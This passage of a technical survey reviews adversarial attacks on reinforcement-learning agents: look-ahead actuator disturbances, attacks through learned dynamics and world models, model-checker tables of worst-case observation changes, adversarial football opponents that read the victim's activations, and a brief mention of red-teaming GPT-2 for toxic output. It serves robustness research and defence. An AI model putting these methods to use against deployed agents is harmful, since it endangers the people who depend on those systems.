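Each attack ran for ten episodes, with $H$ set to 5 and to 10. The myopic attacker and a third attacker, which disturbed the actuators at random, each received $B/H$ per step.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land using vertical and sideways thrusters. With a budget of 3 and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack lowered the PPO policy's score. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack did visible damage and the look-ahead attack did severe damage. The advantage then levelled off as the budget grew, since an attacker that can add more disturbance has less need to time it well. Look-ahead attacks were generally stronger on the other tasks too, by varying amounts. A budget of only 2 let the myopic attack do considerable damage on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, but on Walker the same budget had little effect unless the attacker simulated ahead.

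The most concentrated attacks did less damage than the three-step example suggests. Lee and colleagues compared an $\ell_1$ limit over time, which tends to put the budget into a few strong bursts, with an $\ell_2$ limit, which spreads it more widely, and found that the spread-out attacks did more damage. A burst could switch off the lander's vertical thrusters, but the policy often fired them again in time to avoid a crash. Continuous disturbance left it no time to recover. The example assumes that every unit of the budget used at the doorway does equal harm, but in practice the harm levels off as the push grows, and the victim corrects its course afterwards.

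The comparison between the two attackers also has a gap, because spending the budget unevenly may help even without foresight. Suppose the budget is 5, $H = 5$ and the victim is equally sensitive at every step. If the look-ahead attacker follows the pseudocode with the $\ell_2$ rule and spends as much as it allows, the disturbances have sizes of about 2.2, 1.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, although the simulation gave no reason to prefer any step. The myopic attacker spends 1 each time. If the policy can correct pushes of 1 but not of 2.2, the look-ahead attack does better for a reason unrelated to simulation. A fair test would include an attacker that spends unevenly without a simulator, which Lee and colleagues did not try. Their results show that the whole method works better, but not how much of the gain comes from knowing the environment.

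Lee and colleagues also propose that engineers use the attack to find the actuators that most need protection. On Lunar Lander, most of the disturbance went to the vertical thrusters under both training algorithms. In one episode, the attack lifted the craft off again after it had landed and kept it hovering, which used fuel and lowered the score. On Bipedal Walker, the left hip received the most disturbance in most episodes under the Double DQN policy. A developer already has the weights, simulator and random seeds that the attack requires, while an outsider would have to obtain all of them.

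### Six kinds of environment knowledge

"Access to the environment" can mean many kinds of knowledge, and a copy that the attacker can reset to an exact moment is among the most demanding. The table lists these kinds from least to most demanding, with the corridor robot as the victim.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Alter the present frame to change the robot's next action |
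| Recorded transitions | Study logs of past trips, each entry giving a state, an action and the next state |
| A learned dynamics model | Train a network on such logs and predict the results of actions that are not in them |
| Interaction with a simulator | Run whole trips and see how each attack turns out |
| A resettable copy | Return to the moment before a corner and try a different disturbance |
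| Exact transition probabilities | Calculate the chance of a collision under a given attack, with no trial runs |

An attacker can usually turn a more demanding kind into a less demanding one. For example, a simulator produces recordings, and recordings can train a model. The order is not perfect, because a learned model's predictions may be wrong, but it can start from any state, which an ordinary simulator may not allow.

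Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, study an attacker who corrupts a policy's training data. The attacker's only information about the environment is a record of the states, actions and rewards that the learner collects. Their white-box attacker has the learner's policy and their black-box attacker has to estimate it, but neither knows how the environment works. They point out that even practising in an environment can be too expensive, as in financial trading.

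They also give an example of an attack that backfires because the attacker doesn't know the exact transition probabilities. To reduce a learner's total reward, the attacker steers it towards the action with the lower immediate reward. But that action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the victim. An attacker who knew the probabilities could avoid this. Several earlier poisoning attacks assumed such knowledge, as does the model checker in the next section.

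### Attacks with a learned model

Many attackers could get recordings but not a simulator, so it matters how good a model they need. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attacked teams of cooperating agents. One team was a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with a separate policy for each leg. The attacker knows the policies and can alter what one or more of them observe. For each step, the attacker looks for a small alteration $\Delta s^i$ to agent $i$'s observation that minimises

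$$d\big(f(s_t, a_t),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big), \quad \text{where } a_t^i = \pi^i(s_t^i + \Delta s^i).$$

Here $f$ is a network that predicts the team's next state, $s_{\text{fail}}$ is a state in which the team does badly, and $d$ is the distance between the two. Because the policies and $f$ are all networks, the attacker can compute a gradient from the altered observation through the action to the predicted next state. The attacker can choose $s_{\text{fail}}$ without expert knowledge by taking the state that followed the lowest reward in the recordings.

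Pham and colleagues trained $f$ on a million transitions. For comparison, they also trained an adversary for a million steps, by trial and error, to choose harmful actions for one leg, then used gradients to push that leg's policy towards those actions. When each number in an observation could change by at most 0.05, the attack with the learned model reduced Ant's reward by 66% more on average than this alternative, and by about 500% more than Gaussian noise.

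They then trained a much cruder model in a single pass over a fifth of the data. Its prediction error on test data was 0.79, against 0.33 for the best model and 1.24 for an untrained network, yet the attack worked about as well. This result comes from attacks on one leg of one robot. The attack also looks only one step ahead, so the model just has to predict roughly which alterations bring the next state closer to failure.

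Even a rough model requires suitable data, however. Pham and colleagues collected theirs partly from the trained policies and partly from random actions, so that the model would not fit only the team's normal behaviour. Someone who only watched the robot at work would not have the random-action data.

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned model to attack a driving policy in a simple car-racing game. The attacker places a patterned rectangle beside the track to steer the car to a chosen spot within 25 steps. The attacker knows the policy's weights and trains a second network to predict the next frame from the current frame and action. With both networks, the attacker can compute how each pixel of the pattern affects the predicted scene, and adjust the pattern to bring the predictions closer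 to a picture of the car at the target.

On a straight stretch, the pattern reduced the policy's reward by 18%, while random patterns had no effect. On a left bend, the pattern reduced reward by 32% and random patterns again had no effect. On a right bend, the pattern reduced it by 32% and random patterns by 11%. The car ended up in roughly the right place but not facing the right way.

Buddareddygari and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically learn the dynamics by driving a similar car along the same public road. But their experiment used the learned model for gradients, which the game did not provide, and the simulator for accurate frames. Their pseudocode makes 1,000 passes over the same 25 steps, restarts the simulator with the same seed each time, and takes each actual next frame from it. On a real road, the attacker would have to repeat those 25 steps a thousand times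 under identical conditions or rely on predicted frames throughout, and the experiment did not test either.

### Why the strongest observation attack takes more than the weights

With the weights, an attacker can find the altered frame that changes the victim's present action the most. Finding the series of altered frames that costs the victim the most over a whole episode is a different problem. Huan Zhang and colleagues formalised it in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this process the environment stays as it is, but an attacker may replace what the victim observes in state $s$ with any $\tilde{x}$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{X}(s)$. Let $V(s)$ be the reward that the victim can still expect if the attacker makes the most harmful choice at every step from now on. Then

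$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{X}(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{x}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

An ordinary agent finds its best action by solving an equation of the same form, with a maximum over actions instead of a minimum over altered observations. The attacker therefore faces a reinforcement learning problem in which the environment consists of the victim and its surroundings. The victim's weights give the attacker $\pi(a \mid \tilde{x})$ but not $T$ or $R$, so the attacker can't solve the equation with the weights alone.

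The victim's Q-function adds up future reward on the assumption that the policy acts undisturbed afterwards, so it is an unreliable shortcut for an attacker who plans several steps ahead. Suppose an altered frame sends the corridor robot close to a staircase. If the attacker does nothing more, the robot passes safely and loses 2 points for the detour, which is the loss the Q-values show. If the attacker can also alter the next frame and send the robot down the stairs, for a loss of 50, the first alteration was worth far more than 2.

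When the environment is too large for exact calculation, an attacker can train an attacking network by trial and error against the victim, as SA-RL does for observations. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) did this for actions in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, without using the victim's weights. Their attacker needs a working copy of the victim and its environment, or a surrogate for them, but only has to run the policy. The attacker tried to bring a simulated robot to a goal of its own choosing. After 5 million training steps, the better version of the attack on the simpler robot reached that goal about 11 times per 1,000-step episode, while the victim reached its own goal less than once. Lee and colleagues explain that the weights would have been of limited help, because the victim's policy contains no information about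 which actions lead to the attacker's goal.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes "environment information" in white-box knowledge, along with the policy's structure, parameters and training algorithm. Its black-box attacker knows nothing about the policy but can interact with the environment, and trains a surrogate policy there. Both attackers can therefore practise in the environment, so the difference between their results mainly reflects access to the victim's policy.

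Their attack, AAT, learns from recordings of earlier attacks. It estimates how much each disturbance reduces the victim's long-term reward and accounts for the preceding disturbances when generating the next one. The table gives average scores over ten runs on the Atari game Breakout, with the fast gradient sign method for comparison.

| Victim | No attack | Gradient step, white-box | Gradient step, black-box | AAT, white-box | AAT, black-box |
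|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 | 7 | 28 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 | 8 | 20 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 | 6 | 22 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 | 7 | 20 |

Access to the victim clearly helped both attacks. But AAT, in which the attacker plans and practises, did more damage without the victim's weights than a single gradient step, which involves no planning, did with them. This was true against all four victims.

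Training an attacker doesn't always work better. He and colleagues also tested PA-AD, an older attack that uses reinforcement learning, and it did less damage than the gradient step against all four victims, even with white-box access. AAT is their own method, and their results table doesn't include random noise.

### Agents that contain a model of their environment

For some agents, knowing the policy is hard to separate from knowing the environment, because the agent includes a world model, a network that has learned to predict how the environment changes. The agent trains partly on sequences that this network generates. An attacker who gets the whole agent's weights therefore also gets a learned dynamics model, and moves from the first row of the table of environment knowledge to the third without recording anything.

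Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents of this type, all from the Dreamer family, on 20 simulated tasks, ten with a robot arm and ten involving balance, movement and similar skills. The agents keep a running internal summary of their situation, called the latent state. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the last action, and the agent corrects this prediction using the new camera frame. The attacker has access to all the weights and internal values, and alters the frames.

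Zhang and colleagues designed five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent. They recorded which attack did the most damage for each of the 80 combinations of agent and task.

| Aim of the altered frame | Combinations in which it did most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the agent's estimate of how good its situation is | 32 |
| Make its choice of action more random | 28 |
| Move its action probabilities away from normal | 12 |
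| Shift its latent state | 4 |
| Widen the gap between the predicted and the corrected latent state | 4 |

Only the last two attacks depend on the world model. They were rarely the strongest, but they did far more damage than random noise. On the ten balance and movement tasks, the original Dreamer agent averaged 0.80 out of a maximum of 1 under noise and 0.40 under the attack on its predictions.

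It is less obvious why lowering the value estimate worked so well, since the part of the agent that picks actions does not use that estimate. A likely reason is that the value estimate and the choice of action are both computed from the same latent state, so a frame that lowers the estimate for a good situation probably also makes the agent pick actions as if the situation were different.

Altering the first half of the frames in an episode generally did more damage than altering the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that stay in the latent state after the attack stops, and partly to there being more time left for things to go wrong. Altering only every fourth frame did about as much damage as random noise, because the clean frames in between let the agent correct itself.

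None of the five attacks runs the world model forwards to choose a disturbance by its later effects. An attacker could in principle do this without a random seed or a replay of past actions, because the latent state can be copied directly from the agent. Nobody has shown in these experiments that it would work. A world model learns from the agent's experience, so it may predict badly in the unusual states that an attacker is trying to reach. Pham and colleagues included random actions in their recordings, and Buddareddygari and colleagues added noise to their car's actions, so that their models would cover more than normal behaviour. Errors also build up when a model bases each prediction on its previous one, and the crude model that was good enough to attack Ant had to predict only one step.

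## A model checker that both verifies a policy and finds the worst attack on it

When an environment is small and its exact transition probabilities are known, software can calculate how likely a policy is to fail and how much an attacker could raise that likelihood. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) used the same tool for both calculations in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*. They wanted attacks that cause a chosen failure, not just a lower score. For example, an attacker might want a robot taxi to pick up a passenger and never deliver them, which is a different failure from never picking anyone up.

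### Calculating the chance of a failure

A Markov decision process does not specify which action the agent takes in each state. A fixed policy supplies those actions and turns the process into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Probabilistic model checking uses a program called a model checker to calculate how likely an event is in such a chain. The user describes the environment in a formal language and the event in a logic called PCTL, which can express requirements such as reaching a goal without colliding on the way.

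Suppose the corridor robot is either on open floor or near a wall until it reaches its goal or collides. On open floor its policy drives fast, which takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and close to a wall with probability 0.1. Near a wall the policy brakes, which returns the robot to open floor with probability 0.8 and hits the wall with probability 0.2. If $p_o$ and $p_w$ are the chances of an eventual collision from open floor and from near a wall, then

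$$p_o = 0.1\,p_w, \qquad p_w = 0.2 + 0.8\,p_o,$$

which gives $p_o \approx 0.022$. A thousand simulated trips would typically produce somewhere between 17 and 27 collisions, so they would only estimate this number. Storm, the model checker that Gross and colleagues used, computes it from the whole chain, with only a small numerical error, as Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains.

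A second tool, COOL-MC, connects Storm to trained policies. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats. It works with almost any kind of policy because it uses only the policy's outputs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to language models that choose actions.

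### Property impact and robustness

Gross and colleagues define the property impact of an attack as the absolute difference between the probability of an event with the attack and without it. Suppose an attacker alters the robot's observation near a wall so that the robot drives fast there, hitting the wall with probability 0.9 and otherwise returning to open floor. The chance of a collision starting from open floor rises from 0.022 to 0.091, so the property impact is 0.069.

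This measures a single attack. To cover every attack up to size $\epsilon$, Gross and colleagues collect all the actions that an attacker could get from the policy in each state:

$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(\tilde{s}) : \tilde{s} \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of } s\}.$$

Because $\Omega$ can contain several actions, the Markov chain becomes a decision process again, but now the attacker makes the choices. For an attacker who wants to cause a failure, Storm finds the highest probability that any series of choices can reach:

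$$P^{\max}(s) = \max_{a \in \Omega(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, P^{\max}(s'),$$

with $P^{\max} = 1$ in the failure states. This has the same form as the equation for the strongest observation attack in the previous section, with the probability of failure in place of lost reward.

A policy is $(\epsilon, \alpha)$-robust if no attack of size $\epsilon$ or less changes the probability by more than $\alpha$. Here $\epsilon$ limits the disturbance, and $\alpha$ is the largest change the defender will accept. If the attack near the wall is the only one available, the robot's policy passes with $\alpha = 0.1$ and fails with $\alpha = 0.05$.

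Gross and colleagues illustrate the check with an environment of five states, numbered 0 to 4, in which the attacker can shift the observed number by one. Without interference, the policy never reaches state 2, the forbidden state. But when the system is in state 1, the attacker can report state 2. The policy then takes the action it uses in state 2, which leads from state 1 to state 2. This one false reading raises the probability of reaching the forbidden state from 0 to 1.

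### Results on small environments

The experiments used DQN policies in small simulated environments. The table shows how much three attacks raised the probability of failure. The first is the worst attack the checker found when it could alter one feature of the state. The second applies the fast gradient sign method to the same feature, and the third applies it to the whole observation.

| Failure | Feature and limit | Worst attack on the feature | Gradient attack on the feature | Gradient attack on everything |
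|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on forever with a passenger | "Done" flag, 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives on forever without one | "Done" flag, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Agent hits a moving obstacle | Obstacle's position, 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Power grid blacks out | Non-renewable output, 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
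| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The gradient attacks used the victim's weights but still missed most of the possible damage in several cases. For example, a taxi can strand a passenger only after driving well enough to pick one up. An attack that disrupts every decision can prevent the pickup, whereas the checker can leave the early decisions alone. The checker took between 2 and 65 seconds per case on a laptop.

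In the collision and blackout rows, the gradient attack could alter features that the checker had held fixed, because it targeted the whole observation. It therefore did slightly more damage than the attack the checker had identified as the worst.

### The failed check as an attack plan

To find the highest probability of failure, Storm has to identify the most harmful available action in each state. Users can extract those choices, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents policy extraction as part of the tool's basic workflow. For each harmful action, the attacker looks up an altered observation that makes the policy choose it. This produces a table of instructions such as "in state 1, report state 2", which Gross and colleagues point out could be used directly by an adversary. All the calculation happens in advance, so during the attack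 the adversary only has to recognise the current state and change the observation.

If the policy passes with $\alpha = 0$, no such table exists for that failure, feature and limit. This result covers every method of choosing the disturbances, including methods not yet invented. It also covers attackers who base their choices on past events, because for properties like reaching a forbidden state, an attacker who looks only at the present state can do just as well. If the policy passes with a larger $\alpha$, the checker may still find a harmful attack, but the defender has agreed to tolerate an effect of that size.

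Gross and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the weights and the decision process, but add that the weights "should not be a strict constraint", since another attack could replace the gradient method. The checker depends even less on the weights. If the attacker can shift one feature by one unit, the checker needs the policy's actions for at most three observations per state. An attacker who can submit chosen observations to the policy could therefore build the same attack table without seeing inside the network. Watching the agent would rarely be enough, because the attacker also needs to know what it would do in states it normally avoids. Published weights would help here mainly by letting the attacker query the policy privately as many times as necessary.

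Defenders can use a failed check too, but they have to repair the policy, which can be harder than attacking it. Gross and colleagues trained the taxi policy for 5,000 more episodes under the gradient attack on its "done" flag. The property impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacking any other feature became 1. Defenders could catch such a side effect by checking all the features after each repair.

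Gross's 2026 paper uses this kind of repeated checking to design policies. A language model writes a small network's weights, and Storm checks the resulting policy. If the policy fails, the language model receives the computed probability and tries again. In one run, a repair raised the policy's agreement with known optimal actions to 98.4% but made it violate a fuel safety requirement. After one round of feedback from the checker, the policy met the requirement again. These checks cover normal operation, without an attacker.

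The same mathematics can guard a policy while it runs. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which calculate the risk of each action and block those that are too dangerous. A shield could stop the corridor robot from driving fast near a wall, but only if it had a trustworthy reading of the robot's position. If it relied on the same altered observation as the policy, it could allow the wrong action.

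### What a passed check leaves out

The first restriction is the number of states. Ten features with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations, and a camera frame allows far more. Gross and colleagues had to use a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway with fewer pixels. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that exhaustive analysis becomes intractable in larger environments, and that COOL-MC can save work by building only the states that a policy visits. This helps less in a robustness check because each alternative action that the attacker can trigger may lead to more states. Gross and colleagues therefore recommend their gradient attack for larger problems, where the checker would run out of memory sooner.

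Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to get past this limit to verify teams of five to seven drones, whose joint states were too numerous to check. They replaced each drone's network with a decision tree that chose the same action 97.9% of the time, checked the drones in pairs, and modelled the surrounding drones from recorded runs. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below their threshold of 1%, and the results for safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of simulations with the original networks. This is good evidence about normal flight, but an attacker could look for situations in which the tree and the network disagree.

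An inexact model of the environment is also a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. If the model omits a slippery patch of floor, an attack the checker finds elsewhere in the corridor may still work, and the attacker can try another if it doesn't. The defender's guarantee has to hold everywhere, so a single omission can invalidate it. The weaker kinds of environment knowledge in the previous section can therefore be enough for an attack, but not for a proof that no attack exists.

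Even a correct guarantee can help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, studied image classifiers that come with certificates, each stating how far an image can change without changing the classifier's answer. Their attack searches only outside the certified region. Once an altered image fools the classifier, the certificate for that altered image shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original while still fooling the classifier. This attack found the smallest disturbance 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median disturbance size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Their experiments did not include policies, but a certificate for a policy would at least show an attacker which disturbances to skip.

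### Policies that people can read

A decision tree chooses an action by testing inputs against a series of thresholds. Suppose the corridor robot brakes only when its distance from the wall is below 2.0 metres and its speed is above 0.5 metres per second. At 1.8 metres and 0.9 metres per second, it brakes. To stop it from braking, an attacker can raise the distance reading by 0.2 or lower the speed reading by 0.4. Subtracting the readings from the thresholds therefore both verifies that the robot brakes despite errors smaller than 0.2 in either reading and finds the smallest attack, which is to add 0.2 to the distance.

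Finding the smallest successful disturbance for a single decision tree takes time proportional to the size of the tree, according to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). For a large collection of trees that vote on an answer, the same problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A policy can therefore be hard to certify even if each of its parts is easy to read.

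*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared how long it takes to verify a decision tree and a neural network that play Atari Pong. The tree was trained to imitate a DQN player that read the game from images, but its own input was seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. It achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, too many for a person to take in at a glance. At each of five randomly chosen states, calculating the smallest change that would alter the tree's action took under 2.9 seconds. For a neural policy with the same seven inputs, a specialised verification tool took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. The tool's answers were also less precise.

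The tree was much easier to certify than the neural policy, and anyone with a copy could find the smallest disturbance that works against it just as quickly. But Bastani and colleagues did not compare how large a disturbance each policy could withstand, so their timings do not show that the tree was easier to attack successfully. An attacker needs neither a proof nor the smallest disturbance, so a quick gradient step may be enough against the neural policy, even where verification takes an hour.

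They also tested a tree with 31 nodes on a simplified Pong whose dynamics they knew. It had played perfectly in 50 trial games, but the verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. An opponent who could choose the starting position could have exploited this. Bastani and colleagues corrected the bad action by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved that the corrected tree never lost. The original neural network did not fail from that position, but they could not tell whether it had other weaknesses.

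In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) compared neural network policies with simpler ones, written as short algebraic formulas, on two balancing tasks, including swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. The formulas earned similar average scores but had significantly more starting conditions from which the controller kept failing for a long time, sometimes forever. Very small neural networks had fewer such failures than the formulas. Cyranka and colleagues proved mathematically that these failures exist, and warn that an adversary with the simulator could steer a system into them. The comparison covers how many weaknesses each kind of policy has, not whether being able to read the formula helps anyone find them.

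No published experiment seems to settle that question. Such an experiment would have to compare attacks on a readable policy and an unreadable one of equal skill, under the same limits on the disturbance, and vary whether the attacker could see each policy. It would also have to let the defender check and repair both policies first, since quick verification is the main advantage of a readable policy.

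## Football agents attacked by an opponent that sees their internal state

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, describes an experiment on neural networks that varied how much the attackers could see inside the victim but otherwise trained them in the same way. The attackers were adversarial policies that played simulated football against the victim. The experiment extends an earlier attack in which the opponent could not see inside the victim.

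### Winning by lying on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked policies for two-player games between simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI had trained the victims through self-play, in which a policy practises against older versions of its opponent. The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. If the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

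$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu),$$

where $a_\nu$ is the victim's action. The attacker doesn't know this probability but can learn to win by trial and error, like any other reinforcement learning agent. Training took 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps, so the attacker needed less than 3% as many.

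In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. As in the penalty shoot-out, the adversarial blocker won by lying on the ground, without touching the runner. For the last column of the table, Gleave and colleagues held the runner's reading of the blocker's position constant.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
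|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversarial blocker almost every time. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by blocking well. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

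The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. There the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell down 88% of the time while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The attacker did even worse when the players had four-legged bodies, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the victim's inputs, as with the attacks on images.

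### What the attacker sees inside the victim

In the football experiment, the attacker's network receives the state of the game $s_t$ and a list of numbers $m_t$ from inside the victim. It gets both before choosing its own action for that step. The list can include three kinds of information:

- *Action probabilities.* These show what the victim is likely to do next. Suppose a penalty taker shoots left half the time overall, but in its present position its policy gives "left" a probability of 0.8. A goalkeeper who sees that number can dive left and go the right way 80% of the time, instead of 50%.
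- *The value estimate.* This is the victim's own forecast of its future reward. One side's gain in football is roughly the other's loss, so the attacker can reverse the sign to get a forecast for itself.
- *Activations.* These are the values in the last layer of the victim's network before its outputs. They summarise what the victim has learned to notice about the game, which the attacker would otherwise have to learn from raw images.

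Even with this information, the attacker still has to learn by trial and error. In an attack on pixels, a network computes the victim's action directly from the altered frame, so the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole calculation. An adversarial policy's action first goes through the football simulator, which moves the players and the ball, produces the next frame, and may not award a goal until many steps later. The simulator does not provide gradients, and some of its results change abruptly, since a shot either goes in or misses. The victim's weights show how a change in the frame would affect the victim's action, but not how the attacker's action would change the frame. Pham and colleagues filled this kind of gap with a learned model of the environment, but the football attackers had no such model.

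Instead, the football attackers used PPO, which compares the rewards that follow each action with the rewards the attacker expected. The basic rule behind it adjusts the attacker's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a_t \mid s_t, m_t)\,\big(G_t - V_{\text{adv}}(s_t, m_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the attacker goes on to collect and $V_{\text{adv}}$ is the reward it expected. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. The gradient here passes only through the attacker's own network. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, so each update typically uses thousands of steps.

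The victim's value estimate should therefore help the attacker. If the victim is close to scoring and estimates its reward at 0.6, an attacker with access to that estimate can put its own expected reward at −0.6. If the attacker then clears the ball and the final reward is 0, the result is 0.6 better than expected, and training makes the clearance more likely in future. An attacker that had missed the danger would have expected 0, so training would not have reinforced the clearance. The researchers fed $m_t$ into both the first and the last fully connected layers of the attacker's network, partly so that the last layer could reverse the sign of the victim's estimate. However, the victim was trained to make that estimate against other opponents, so it may be misleading once an adversary makes the victim play unusually badly.

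The attacker gets no new information from $m_t$, because both players observe the same game state and the victim's fixed network computes $m_t$ from that state. With unlimited practice, an attacker could learn an equally good strategy from the game state alone, so seeing inside this victim can only make learning faster or easier. Seeing inside a victim that has a memory or its own camera could provide new information, because the attacker might not know what that victim had seen.

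### The football experiment

The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Each victim controls a team of 11 and chooses among 19 actions. It sees a simplified picture of the pitch at four successive moments, showing both teams, the ball and the active player. It earns 1 point for a goal, loses 1 for conceding, and earns 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch that it advances the ball.

For the first 25 million steps, the victims played against a simple rule-based program and were rewarded for varied play. For the rest of training, they played against another trained agent and were penalised for varied play, which made them more predictable. The researchers wanted predictable victims because the attackers then behaved more consistently. This predictability may also have made the victims easier to exploit, so the results might not carry over to less predictable ones.

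They then trained four kinds of attacker for 50 million steps each. The black-box attacker saw only the game. The other three also saw part of the victim's internal state, and all of them learned faster and finished with higher average scores than it did. The table gives the p value for each comparison, which is the probability of an advantage at least this large if access to the internal state made no difference.

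| What the attacker saw besides the game | p value against the black-box attacker |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities and value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Activations | 0.00001 |
| All three | 0.00002 |

The two attackers that saw the victim's activations did best. After 5 million steps, they did as well as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. Also giving an attacker the victim's action probabilities and value estimate made little difference, probably because the victim computes both from its activations.

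The p values are good evidence that the advantage was real, but its source is unclear. The activations come from a network with 50 million steps of football experience, while the attackers start with none. The activations may have revealed this particular victim's weaknesses, or they may have spared the attacker from learning to interpret the game from scratch. If the latter, an attacker might do just as well with activations from a football agent it had trained itself. The experiment did not include such an attacker, so we can't tell which explanation is right. This matters for disclosure, because keeping the victim's weights secret would not prevent the second kind of help.

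The researchers also attacked the language model GPT-2 to make it produce toxic text. The white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box ones but finished with about the same results.

### Knowing the weights and reading the victim during play

The football attackers could read the victim's internal state at every step, which is different from having its weights. An attacker with the weights can run a copy of the victim, but to reproduce the victim's current activations, it must also know what the victim is observing. In the football game, this was easy to know because both players observed the same state. An attacker who had downloaded the corridor robot's weights would also need its camera feed and would have to run the copy fast enough to react.

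An attacker could instead read the robot's internal state live without having the weights, for example by intercepting diagnostic data that the robot sends to its operators. This attacker would know how the robot was responding at that moment, but could not check how it would respond in other situations, compute gradients, or practise against a private copy.

Reading an agent's internal state during play can help an attacker even when having the agent's weights would not. Suppose a penalty taker chooses left or right at random with equal probability. A goalkeeper who has the penalty taker's weights learns only those probabilities and still guesses wrong half the time, but one who can read the choice before the kick always dives to the correct side. The football attackers saw the probabilities but not the chosen action, so the experiment did not test this stronger kind of access.

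It also leaves open whether an attacker needs access during the match. The attackers saw $m_t$ both while training and while playing. PPO uses the value estimate $V_{\text{adv}}$ only in training, so an attacker could use $m_t$ to improve that estimate without giving $m_t$ to the playing policy. It could then train using stolen weights and play without live access to the victim's internal state. The researchers did not test this version. If it worked, cutting off live access would offer little protection once the weights had leaked.

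### Do white-box attacks favour the defender?

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* argues that these attacks favour the defender because developers usually have white-box access to the agent and attackers do not. It adds that developers can take precautions to prevent attackers from gaining that access.

The argument depends on the weights staying private. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have to publish them, for instance because they used open-source software whose licence requires it, and cite Tesla's Autopilot as an example. After publication, the developer may still have a head start from testing before release, but cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded.

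Publishing an agent's weights can help even a black-box attacker, who never inspects them but can run the agent to practise against it. Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection of trained agents, so nothing limited how often they could play against them. If OpenAI had offered those agents only through an online service, it could have limited the number of games or noticed someone playing for 20 million steps.

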